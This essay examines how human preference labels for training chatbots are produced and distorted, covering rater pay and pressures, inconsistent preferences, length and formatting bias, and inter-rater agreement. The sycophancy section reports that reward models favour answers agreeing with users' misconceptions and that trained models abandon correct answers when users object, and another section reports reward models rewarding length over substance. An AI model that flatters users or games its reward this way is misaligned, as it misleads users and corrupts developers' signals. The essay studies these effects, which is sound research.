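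Advertised pay varies widely even within a single kind of work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, compares median advertised rates for roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 an hour at the data company Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates do not show how many people were hired, how many hours they worked, or how much of that time was unpaid.

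### From the first interview to the last task

Workers can spend hours trying to get onto a project before they are paid anything. Applicants to Mercor talk on camera to an AI interviewer. Those who get an offer sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. Platforms may then require training or tests. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker, John, who spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. It reports that many remote workers in Europe and the United States are not paid for training, meetings or breaks.

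TIME reported researchers' finding that 250 workers on five platforms popular with AI companies spent 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work, applying for it and taking tests. With that time included, they averaged $2.15 an hour.

Raters who pass the tests still have to get tasks. At Mindrift, a platform that the Pulitzer Center investigated in 2025, workers described waiting weeks or months without any. On one Mercor project, managers would announce new tasks half an hour before they arrived, and workers would drop whatever they were doing to complete as many as they could before the tasks ran out. A limited supply of tasks rewards speed even where the pay is hourly, because a rater who works slowly leaves more of the tasks to others.

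Many contractors set an average estimated time for each task. More than half of the surveyed American workers who had such estimates told the Communications Workers of America that the times were often too short to do the task accurately. John's platform paid a lower rate for time beyond the expected hours. Mercor recorded what workers did on their computers with a program called Insightful, and could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive.

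Chris, a former television writer who worked for Mercor, saw colleagues mention that they had exceeded the target time on a difficult task and then disappear from the project the next day. Chris began turning the time tracker off while reading instructions and whenever a task ran over, and finished the work unpaid. When workers do this, the contractor's records also understate how long careful rating takes. If a task needs 50 minutes but the tracker records 30, the manager has no reason to extend the target.

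A reviewer may accept, return or score finished work. Platforms can also plant test questions among the ordinary ones. Each test looks like another pair of answers, but the platform already has a gold label for it and counts a different choice as a mistake. Because raters don't know which questions are tests, a few tests can influence how they approach all the other questions.

The final sanction is losing access, often without an explanation. Workers on Surge AI's platform have learned they were out of a job only when they logged in and found an empty dashboard. In an extract published by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler describes getting and losing work on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

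Developers cause some of this instability. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry may ask a contractor for chemists, who produce a batch of data. Work stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then ask for slightly different data. If the new instructions make each task slower, the contractor's original price is too low, and the contractor can make up the difference by cutting pay or shortening the target time. The later batch then comes from people working under different instructions and more pressure, though the labels may look the same as the earlier ones.

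Contractors can handle these stops and starts cheaply because most of the workers are officially self-employed. The contractor does not owe them overtime or paid leave, so having too many people on call costs little. Workers have challenged this arrangement in court. Scale AI settled claims that it had misclassified workers, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account by the law firm King & Siegel. A similar case against Mercor began in Texas in May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company has asked the judge to send the case to arbitration.

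### Why it can pay to predict the reviewer

These controls can give raters a reason to report something other than what they think. The argument is short:

1. A rater's income depends on the contractor accepting the work.
2. The contractor accepts work that matches a reviewer's judgement or a gold label.
3. A rater who expects the reviewer to disagree will therefore earn more by giving the reviewer's answer than by giving a personal judgement.

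The first premise is literally true at Mindrift, which pays for each accurately completed task. It holds less directly for raters paid by the hour, who are still paid the same for work a reviewer dislikes but may not get tasks later.

The second premise holds less consistently. It is true of planted test questions, because a rater passes by choosing the gold label. A human reviewer may accept an unexpected choice if the rater explains it well, but some projects limit how raters can explain their choices. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler describes grading a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 according to a guide that prescribed how it should respond, then entering a justification, which raters on the project had to copy from the guide. A developer reading these justifications would learn which part of the guide the rater had cited, but not necessarily what had led to the score.

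Suppose the rater in the career example checks the statistic in answer B, finds it is wrong, and thinks A is better. The reviewer has not noticed the mistake and prefers B, which is more detailed. The task pays $6 if the reviewer accepts the label and nothing otherwise, and the rater guesses there is a 30 per cent chance that the reviewer will be persuaded that A is better. Choosing A is then worth 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 on average and choosing B is worth 0.7 × $6 = $4.20, so the honest choice costs the rater $2.40 on average.

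The threat of losing future work can matter more than the fee. Say the rater expects to earn another $3,000 from the project, and each rejection adds one percentage point to the chance of removal. A rejection then costs a further $30 on average. If p is the chance that the reviewer will agree with the rater's own view, the expected gain from predicting the reviewer is

(1 − 2p) × ($6 + $30)

When p is 0.3, this comes to $14.40. It falls to zero at p = 0.5, and above that the rater does better by being honest.

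The rater's choice therefore depends a lot on whether they can change the reviewer's mind. A note linking to the correct figure might raise p from 0.3 to 0.8, which would make A the better choice. But the note takes time to write, and the reviewer, who may also be working to a target time, has to open the link. An appeal would help for the same reason, if the rater is still on the project when somebody reads it.

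The example also assumes that the rater has already found the mistake. A rater with ten minutes per task may never look for it. Checking a statistic takes effort, and the rater isn't rewarded for finding an error that the reviewer is likely to miss. Failing to check may well be a bigger problem than knowingly giving the wrong answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

To the developer, the result can look like an improvement. Suppose 100 answers each contain one false claim. The rater spots 50 and the reviewer spots 20, including 10 that both catch. They agree about 50 answers: the 10 that both flagged and the 40 that neither did. The reviewer rejects the 40 flags that only the rater raised, and the rater gradually learns to flag what the reviewer would. If the rater comes to match the reviewer perfectly, agreement rises from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, but the number of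 false claims they find between them falls from 60 to 20.

Predicting what the reviewer would say is sometimes useful. If the developer wants raters to extend its designers' judgement, in Coyne's sense, then the rater's job is to work out what the designers would say. Prediction can also help when the reviewer knows more than the rater, as a cardiologist probably would when reviewing a general rater's verdict on heart medication. It does harm when the rater has noticed something the reviewer missed, or when the developer wants the rater's own reaction. For example, if a rater finds a joke offensive but marks it as fine because they expect the reviewer to do so, the developer doesn't learn that the joke offended them.

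Labels can also drift towards the reviewer's view when every rater answers sincerely. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If a company keeps the raters who agree with it and drops the rest, the labels will lean towards the company's opinions. Nobody could tell from the finished labels alone whether raters had adjusted their answers to suit the company or the company had selected raters who already agreed with it. Anthropic's 2022 project avoided this pressure because it did not select for agreement, though its raters had a reason to write conversations that would impress the researchers.

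### What researchers have measured

The low pay, short time limits and sudden dismissals are well documented, but their effect on labels is much less well documented. The Communications Workers of America conclude that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems, and the survey supports this with workers' own opinions: 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Workers are well placed to notice when they don't have enough time for a job. But a union campaigning on their behalf collected the answers, and nobody compared the labels they produced under short and longer time limits.

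Members of the US Congress made a similar claim in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, writing that surveillance and low wages "risk the quality of the AI systems". That is plausible, but they gave no measurements to support it.

Experiments on older kinds of online work suggest that better pay may not produce better labels. In 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, did more work when they were paid more, but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The tasks included sorting images and finding words in puzzles, which take much less judgement than comparing two answers about somebody's career.

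In a 2011 experiment that bears more closely on the incentive argument, Shaw, Horton and Chen tried a range of financial and social incentives on online workers analysing content. Most made little difference, but workers gave more accurate answers when the researchers both offered them money and asked them to think about how their peers would respond. So anticipating other people's answers can make a rater more careful. This makes sense when the peers can see the right answer too, but it would not help with the false statistic in B, which most peers would miss.

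Neither experiment tested raters of modern chatbots, and there is little causal evidence about how time limits, fatigue and planted questions affect their work. A contractor could fairly easily get some by inserting false claims into some of a few hundred pairs of answers. It would randomly assign raters to a short or long time limit, and to pay that did or did not depend on a reviewer's approval. Comparing the number of false claims each group caught would measure how much the time limit and pay rule mattered. Contractors already record times, reviews and payments, so the main expense would be the raters' wages.

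### When raters use chatbots themselves

Pressure to work quickly also gives raters a reason to hand the job to an AI model. A retail expert on one project had to write requests that a chatbot would fail to carry out. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

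Data companies forbid raters to use language models because they are selling human judgement, but the practice is not new. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. In a follow-up, Veselovsky and others estimated the share at around 30 per cent on a summarising task with no rule against it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

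These figures can't be applied directly to comparisons. A chatbot saves raters more effort on summarising, which takes longer than clicking on A or B. But chatbot use is much harder to detect in a click, because there is no writing style to examine. Asking raters to justify their choices in writing provides more evidence, but also gives them more reason to use a chatbot.

A developer that unknowingly collects a chatbot's choices would mistake them for people's preferences. Two raters who consult the same chatbot would probably agree more often, so the usual check for careless work, which measures agreement, might score them higher. The developer would then be paying human rates for an AI judge that it had not chosen or tested. Monitoring software can catch some of this, but one such program, Insightful, records only what happens while it is switched on.

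### The replies from workers and companies

Some raters like the work. The Communications Workers of America, in an otherwise highly critical report, note that workers value the work's flexibility and accessibility. One playwright was earning $10,000 a month from training data. A former journalist enjoyed her first Mercor project and thought the pay was very good, though she lost the project within days. A Mercor spokesperson said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job, while the work is project-based contract work that may extend, pause or end at any time.

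This is a fair reply to some of the complaints about job security, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the labels. A rater who has freely chosen unpredictable work still has a reason to avoid rejections, and may have a stronger one if they have no other income.

Companies also point to what they pay specialists. Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier lists expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, according to Dawn, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 and above elsewhere. High pay probably helps the data most by attracting people who can recognise a subtle error, but it also raises the cost of losing the job. In the earlier example, a rater with $30,000 of future work at stake, instead of $3,000, would lose $300 on average from each rejection and gain $122.40 by siding with a reviewer who was probably wrong. High pay is most useful when the expert can overrule the reviewer,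 or at least appeal to another expert.

After criticism that contractors had to rate Gemini's answers on subjects they did not know, Google said that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. If so, a mistaken label from one of those raters would not feed straight into the model's reward, but it could still influence the model through the people who build it. If a team uses average ratings to decide which of two versions to keep, the raters' mistakes can affect that decision, especially if the mistakes consistently favour one version's style. In its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google also lists human-preference data among the training material, but does not say whether any of it came from contractors like GlobalLogic.

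## What choosing one answer over another measures

Suppose a rater with plenty of time, a good hourly wage and no reviewer to please compares the two answers about regaining enthusiasm for a career and chooses A. Even then, the label records only that this person picked A over B on this occasion. Developers usually also assume that the rater already had a preference between the two answers and that the question revealed it.

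Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish four things a rater's answer can record.

### Four kinds of answer

A *stable preference* is a view that the rater holds over time. A rater who values plain, practical advice will choose A today and again next week, even if A and B swap places on the screen.

A *constructed preference* is a preference that a rater forms while choosing, from whatever comes to mind. The rater may choose answer A because it is easy to follow, then on another day notice that answer B is more detailed and choose that. Both choices are sincere and show something the rater cares about, but neither predicts the other well.

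A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view. If one reply opens with "Sure!" and the other with "Of course!", a rater may have no preference but still has to click on something to reach the next task.

A *measurement artifact* comes from the task itself. A rater who misreads the scale, or who clicks the left-hand answer when tired, produces labels that depend little on the answers.

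These ideas predate chatbots. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but gave one anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described people who have relevant considerations in mind but no ready-made ranking of the options. They may choose one option and then score the rejected one higher. Bansal and colleagues found a similar reversal when scores and comparisons of Alpaca's answers produced opposite winners.

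A single label cannot show which of the four it is. In Ghafouri and colleagues' notation, a rater's underlying preference can be 1, 0 or ∅ (no preference), but the rater can only enter 1 or 0. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask again after changing something that should not affect the answer. Repeating the question later can expose non-attitudes, rewording it can expose constructed preferences, and swapping the order of the answers can expose careless clicking. None of these tests would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else, because that rater answers consistently.

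### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with 21 models and scored the replies out of 100. They looked for cases where the same person had scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 such pairs, with gaps that ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They then read each case and decided which kind of answer it was.

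| Classification | Pairs | Average gap | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

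The 57 per cent is a share of these 44 pairs. The researchers selected the pairs because the scores disagreed, and left out everyone who gave a reply the same score twice, so the figure can't be applied to all labels.

The wider counts don't give a reliable rate either. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts, or 20 per cent, had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply. In the others, the person read two different replies and may have had good reason to score them differently. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of similar prompts, the rate is about 55 per cent.

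The classification also depends on which reasons for a preference the researchers could think of. They counted all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to like such a reply more on one occasion than another. But a rater who saw a greeting beside a warmer one might score it lower, just as Bansal's raters changed their verdicts when they could see an alternative.

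Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of the 281 cases where one person had scored both prompts, the scores were more than 30 points apart. The widest gap was 100 points, between two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that used different technical terms.

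The averages for each pair are more informative than that extreme case. Two prompts asked how to find security flaws in an app, and 22 per cent of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. But the average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some raters scored the first prompt higher and others the second. For the reactor prompts, 24 per cent of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would average out the individual differences on the security prompts, but it would not remove the gap between the reactor averages. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the two reactor requests.

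### When inconsistency changes the result

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B. Of the 60 who have a real view, 48 prefer A and 12 prefer B. If the other 40 have no view and click at random, they add about 20 votes to each side, and A wins by about 68 to 32. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from ln(48/12) ≈ 1.39 to ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75, but A still scores higher.

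Now suppose that the 40 undecided raters all click on B, the longer answer. B wins by 52 to 48, although most of the raters with a preference preferred A.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Neither result shows that the more consistent raters were right. A rater who gives almost every prompt a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference in scores. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their ratings less weight, would produce a better reward model.

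Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for raters' inconsistency. They report that it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear-cut items consistently. It also varied with the wording and the type of content, and raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predicted it. The cause matters because, if it is inattention, developers could fix most of the inconsistency by giving clearer instructions and dropping careless raters.

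This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the greeting. With the reactor prompts, carelessness alone would scatter scores in both directions and would not explain why one wording averaged 15 points more than the other. But when somebody scores a greeting 10, 50 and 100, nobody can tell from the scores whether that person had no view or didn't bother. An attention check doesn't settle this, because it only shows that the person was attentive during the check.

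Neither dataset shows how often people reverse a choice between the same two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than scoring something abstract, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The risk of a reversal is greater when the answers are close or the question is about values. Something superficial, such as length, could also tip the choice in those cases.

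### How a slight lean towards length grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer of two answers wins a comparison. One of their datasets came from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared long answers to questions. People favoured the longer answer only slightly, choosing it 55.7 per cent of the time.

Training made the preference for longer answers much stronger. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. RLHF with this reward model then raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

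Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the higher reward came from length by sorting the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and comparing answers from before and after training within each band. For WebGPT, improvement within the bands accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain in reward. For technical answers from the website Stack Exchange, where the labels came from upvotes, it accounted for 53 per cent.

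In one experiment, researchers discarded the reward model and rewarded the system only for approaching a target length. On the WebGPT questions, its answers beat those of the starting model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary RLHF. However, AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves.

The raters' slight preference for longer answers grew because reward models easily learn to favor length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most of the comparisons, and that their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when those predictions were wrong. The raters may still have been right to choose longer answers, since a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs.

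### Useful detail and padding

A user might ask how long to boil an egg. One answer is "About seven minutes." A longer answer gives six minutes for a runny yolk, eight for a soft one and eleven for a hard one, all starting in boiling water. A user who wants a hard-boiled egg needs the extra detail.

Another long answer praises eggs, notes that timing depends on several factors, puts "about seven minutes" in bold under a heading, and wishes the user happy cooking. It looks more thorough than the short answer but contains the same useful information. If a rater prefers each long answer to the short one, a developer who compares only word counts will see the longer answer win both times.

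One way to correct for length is to balance the data, discarding some comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and the longer answer adds useful detail in half of them and padding in the other half. Raters choose the longer answer in 45 of the 50 pairs with detail and 35 of the 50 with padding, so it wins 80 times in all. The developer randomly discards 60 of those 80 wins, to match the 20 wins for shorter answers. On average, this leaves:

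- about 11 wins and 5 losses for the longer answer where it adds detail
- about 9 wins and 15 losses where it adds padding

The labels left after balancing favour detail and count against padding, as the developer wanted, but 60 per cent of the data is gone. Balancing also worked only because raters liked detail more than padding. If they had liked padding more, the remaining labels would still have favoured it.

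Singhal and colleagues had mixed results with this method. On the Stack Exchange data, balancing led to answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted people's choices with 52.6 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward was no more reliable, since training with the penalty failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

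Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one. When the researchers estimated the effects of several features together, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11 per cent better odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 per cent. An equivalent increase in the variety of vocabulary would raise it to 53.9 per cent. Long answers also tended to have more bold text and lists, so the separate contributions of length and layout are uncertain.

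Zilinskas and colleagues also recalculated the ranking of models, adjusting for features such as formatting and length. This estimates which model would win if the answers looked alike, but it also removes any credit for layout that helps the reader, such as numbered steps in a recipe. *compar:IA* (2026), an earlier account of the arena, describes style as hard to separate from genuine preference and notes that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

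### Agreement with the user

Agreement is even harder to separate from quality, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's views. They then fitted a formula like the one behind reward models:

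P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A shows the feature more, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight. The researchers estimated all the weights together, so the weight for agreement reflects only choices that the other features do not also explain.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. The method can only separate the effects of features that are on the list and that GPT-4 judged correctly. If answers that agreed with the user were also better in some way that GPT-4 missed, the method would wrongly attribute raters' preference for that quality to agreement.

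Sharma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment where they knew which answer was true. They wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and gave five crowd workers a pair of answers to each. One answer persuasively agreed with the user, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging replies to someone else who supposedly held the misconception, so the experiment tested whether they could spot a false answer, not whether they enjoyed being told they were right.

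The researchers gave the same task to Claude 2's reward model, which had been trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the false answer higher for 95 per cent of all the misconceptions.

To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. This reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. When the unmodified reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, its choice was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers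 was truthful.

A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the agreement that raters reward is deserved. It used an AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92 per cent of the time, to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

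The results differ between valid and invalid claims. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Since Sharma and colleagues used the same dataset, some of the effect they found was probably warranted agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the difference for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, well above the 14.2 for valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, the same difference was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. People who compare answers therefore don't generally prefer flattery, though Arena voters do seem to favour it on moral questions, perhaps because they are judging replies to their own messages.

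When most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, even if raters favoured it only where it was warranted. WebGPT's reward model learned to favour longer answers in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the data separately for each type of claim and reweighting it where raters have favoured unwarranted agreement.

Comparisons may not be the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict the next word rarely abandoned an answer when a user objected, while every version with later training sometimes did. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

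### Features that nobody listed in advance

Sharma and colleagues could only test the features they had thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features from the data. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder uses these differences to learn 32 recurring ways in which the answers in a dataset differ, about four of which appear in a typical pair. An AI model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

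A dataset can measure preferences only about the ways its answers differ. If both answers are always equally polite, we can't learn from people's choices whether they value politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but they produced the answers differently. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they offered practical steps or advice about mindset. The same person therefore could not have expressed the same preferences in both datasets.

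Movva and colleagues then measured how an answer's features affected its chance of being chosen. In Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, headings, lists and bold text raised that chance by 19 percentage points, even at the same length, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, as did complying with violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer in LMArena and on Reddit but hurt it in Anthropic's data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that raters in other datasets favoured politeness but arena voters did not. A developer who pools these datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

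A feature that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 points. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on these labels might give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

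Some of Community Alignment's raters wrote down why they chose an answer, which allows a partial check on the method. In 60 per cent of cases, the reason matched at least one feature the method had found in that pair of answers, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features that were absent from the pair. However, people's explanations can be wrong, and Movva and colleagues describe their results as correlations.

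In LMArena, many voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. The researchers swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 comparisons where the feature for this preference was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on safety tests rose from 8.9 per cent to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and its performance on other tests barely changed.

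Developers who adjust for length are trying to estimate what voters would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. Swapped labels instead record the researchers' judgement of which answer should have won. The LMArena voters had seen the refusals and rejected them, and there is little reason to think they misjudged their own preference.

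## Disagreement between raters and what averaging does to it

Developers often cannot see whether raters disagree about an answer, because only one person judges it. OpenAI, for example, had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, to save money. When several people judge the same pair of answers, they often choose differently, and the developer has to work out whether the minority made a mistake or wanted something else.

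### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If two raters each mark 90 per cent of answers as safe, they will usually agree even if neither of them reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater used the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

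In the table, one pair of raters chooses between answers A and B, and another pair marks answers as safe or unsafe. Each pair judges 100 items.

| | Choosing A or B | Marking safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the first label (A, or safe) | 41 | 81 |
| Both give the second label (B, or unsafe) | 41 | 1 |
| They give different labels | 18 | 18 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
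| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

The raters in the second column each marked 10 answers as unsafe. By chance, they would both say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. That adds up to 82 per cent, which is how often they agreed. They both marked the same answer as unsafe only once, as two people would be expected to if each picked ten answers at random.

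Researchers also use weighted kappa, which treats a large gap between two scores as worse than a small one. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The choice of measure can affect which group of raters appears to agree most. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. On a measure of reliability between raters, Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did. But white raters agreed the most when the researchers looked at how many raters in each group chose that group's most popular label.

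### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's two groups of raters agreed among themselves 72.6 and 77.3 per cent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these rates give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, so knowing the task well did not remove the disagreement.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports lower agreement, about 63 per cent, or a kappa of about 0.26 on the same assumption. This is agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters, whereas OpenAI's figures are for agreement among raters, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's raters agreed with one another less than OpenAI's did.

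Newer datasets also show a lot of disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.39. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, which made the raters appear to agree more than they did.

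*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared people with an AI judge, OpenAI's o3 model. It had 468 online workers assess 900 chatbot answers, with about five assessments per answer. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32 (Krippendorff's alpha), while agreement between o3 and the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers tended to side with o3 in the cases they reviewed where it and the workers disagreed, and suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge or time. But a judge can match an average closely without being more accurate than the people whose ratings were averaged. If half of a group likes long answers and half likes short ones, a judge with moderate tastes will be closer to the average than anyone in the group.

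### What agreement leaves open

Raters can agree and still share a mistake, as when Anthropic's raters favoured answers with broken web links. In the DICES data, a large crowd and company experts who write safety guidelines both labelled all 350 conversations. Each expert label came from one person and was checked by a group of five. The crowd's majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34 per cent of conversations. On 30 per cent, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and on 4 per cent the reverse happened.

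One person's mistake rarely changes the result when about a hundred people vote, so careless clicks are unlikely to explain such a lopsided gap. The crowd may have missed harms that the experts knew to look for, or the experts may have used a stricter definition of "unsafe" than most people would. Adding more raters of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

Low agreement does not show that raters are careless. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and still found a lot of disagreement among the remaining 104.

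### Four sources of disagreement

Raters may disagree because somebody made an error, the prompt is ambiguous, they understand a word in the instructions differently, or they have different values or tastes. A developer can try to tell these causes apart by changing one thing and asking again.

| Source | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater overlooks a false statistic | Raters change their labels when they have more time or see the correct figure |
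| Ambiguous prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could ask for a description or an imitation | Disagreement falls once the person who wrote the prompt explains it |
| Different readings of a word | One rater counts an incorrect answer as harmful and another does not | Disagreement falls once the instructions define the word |
| Different values or tastes | One rater wants a refusal to a question about hitting a pet and another wants an answer | Disagreement survives the other changes, and each rater gives the same label again later |

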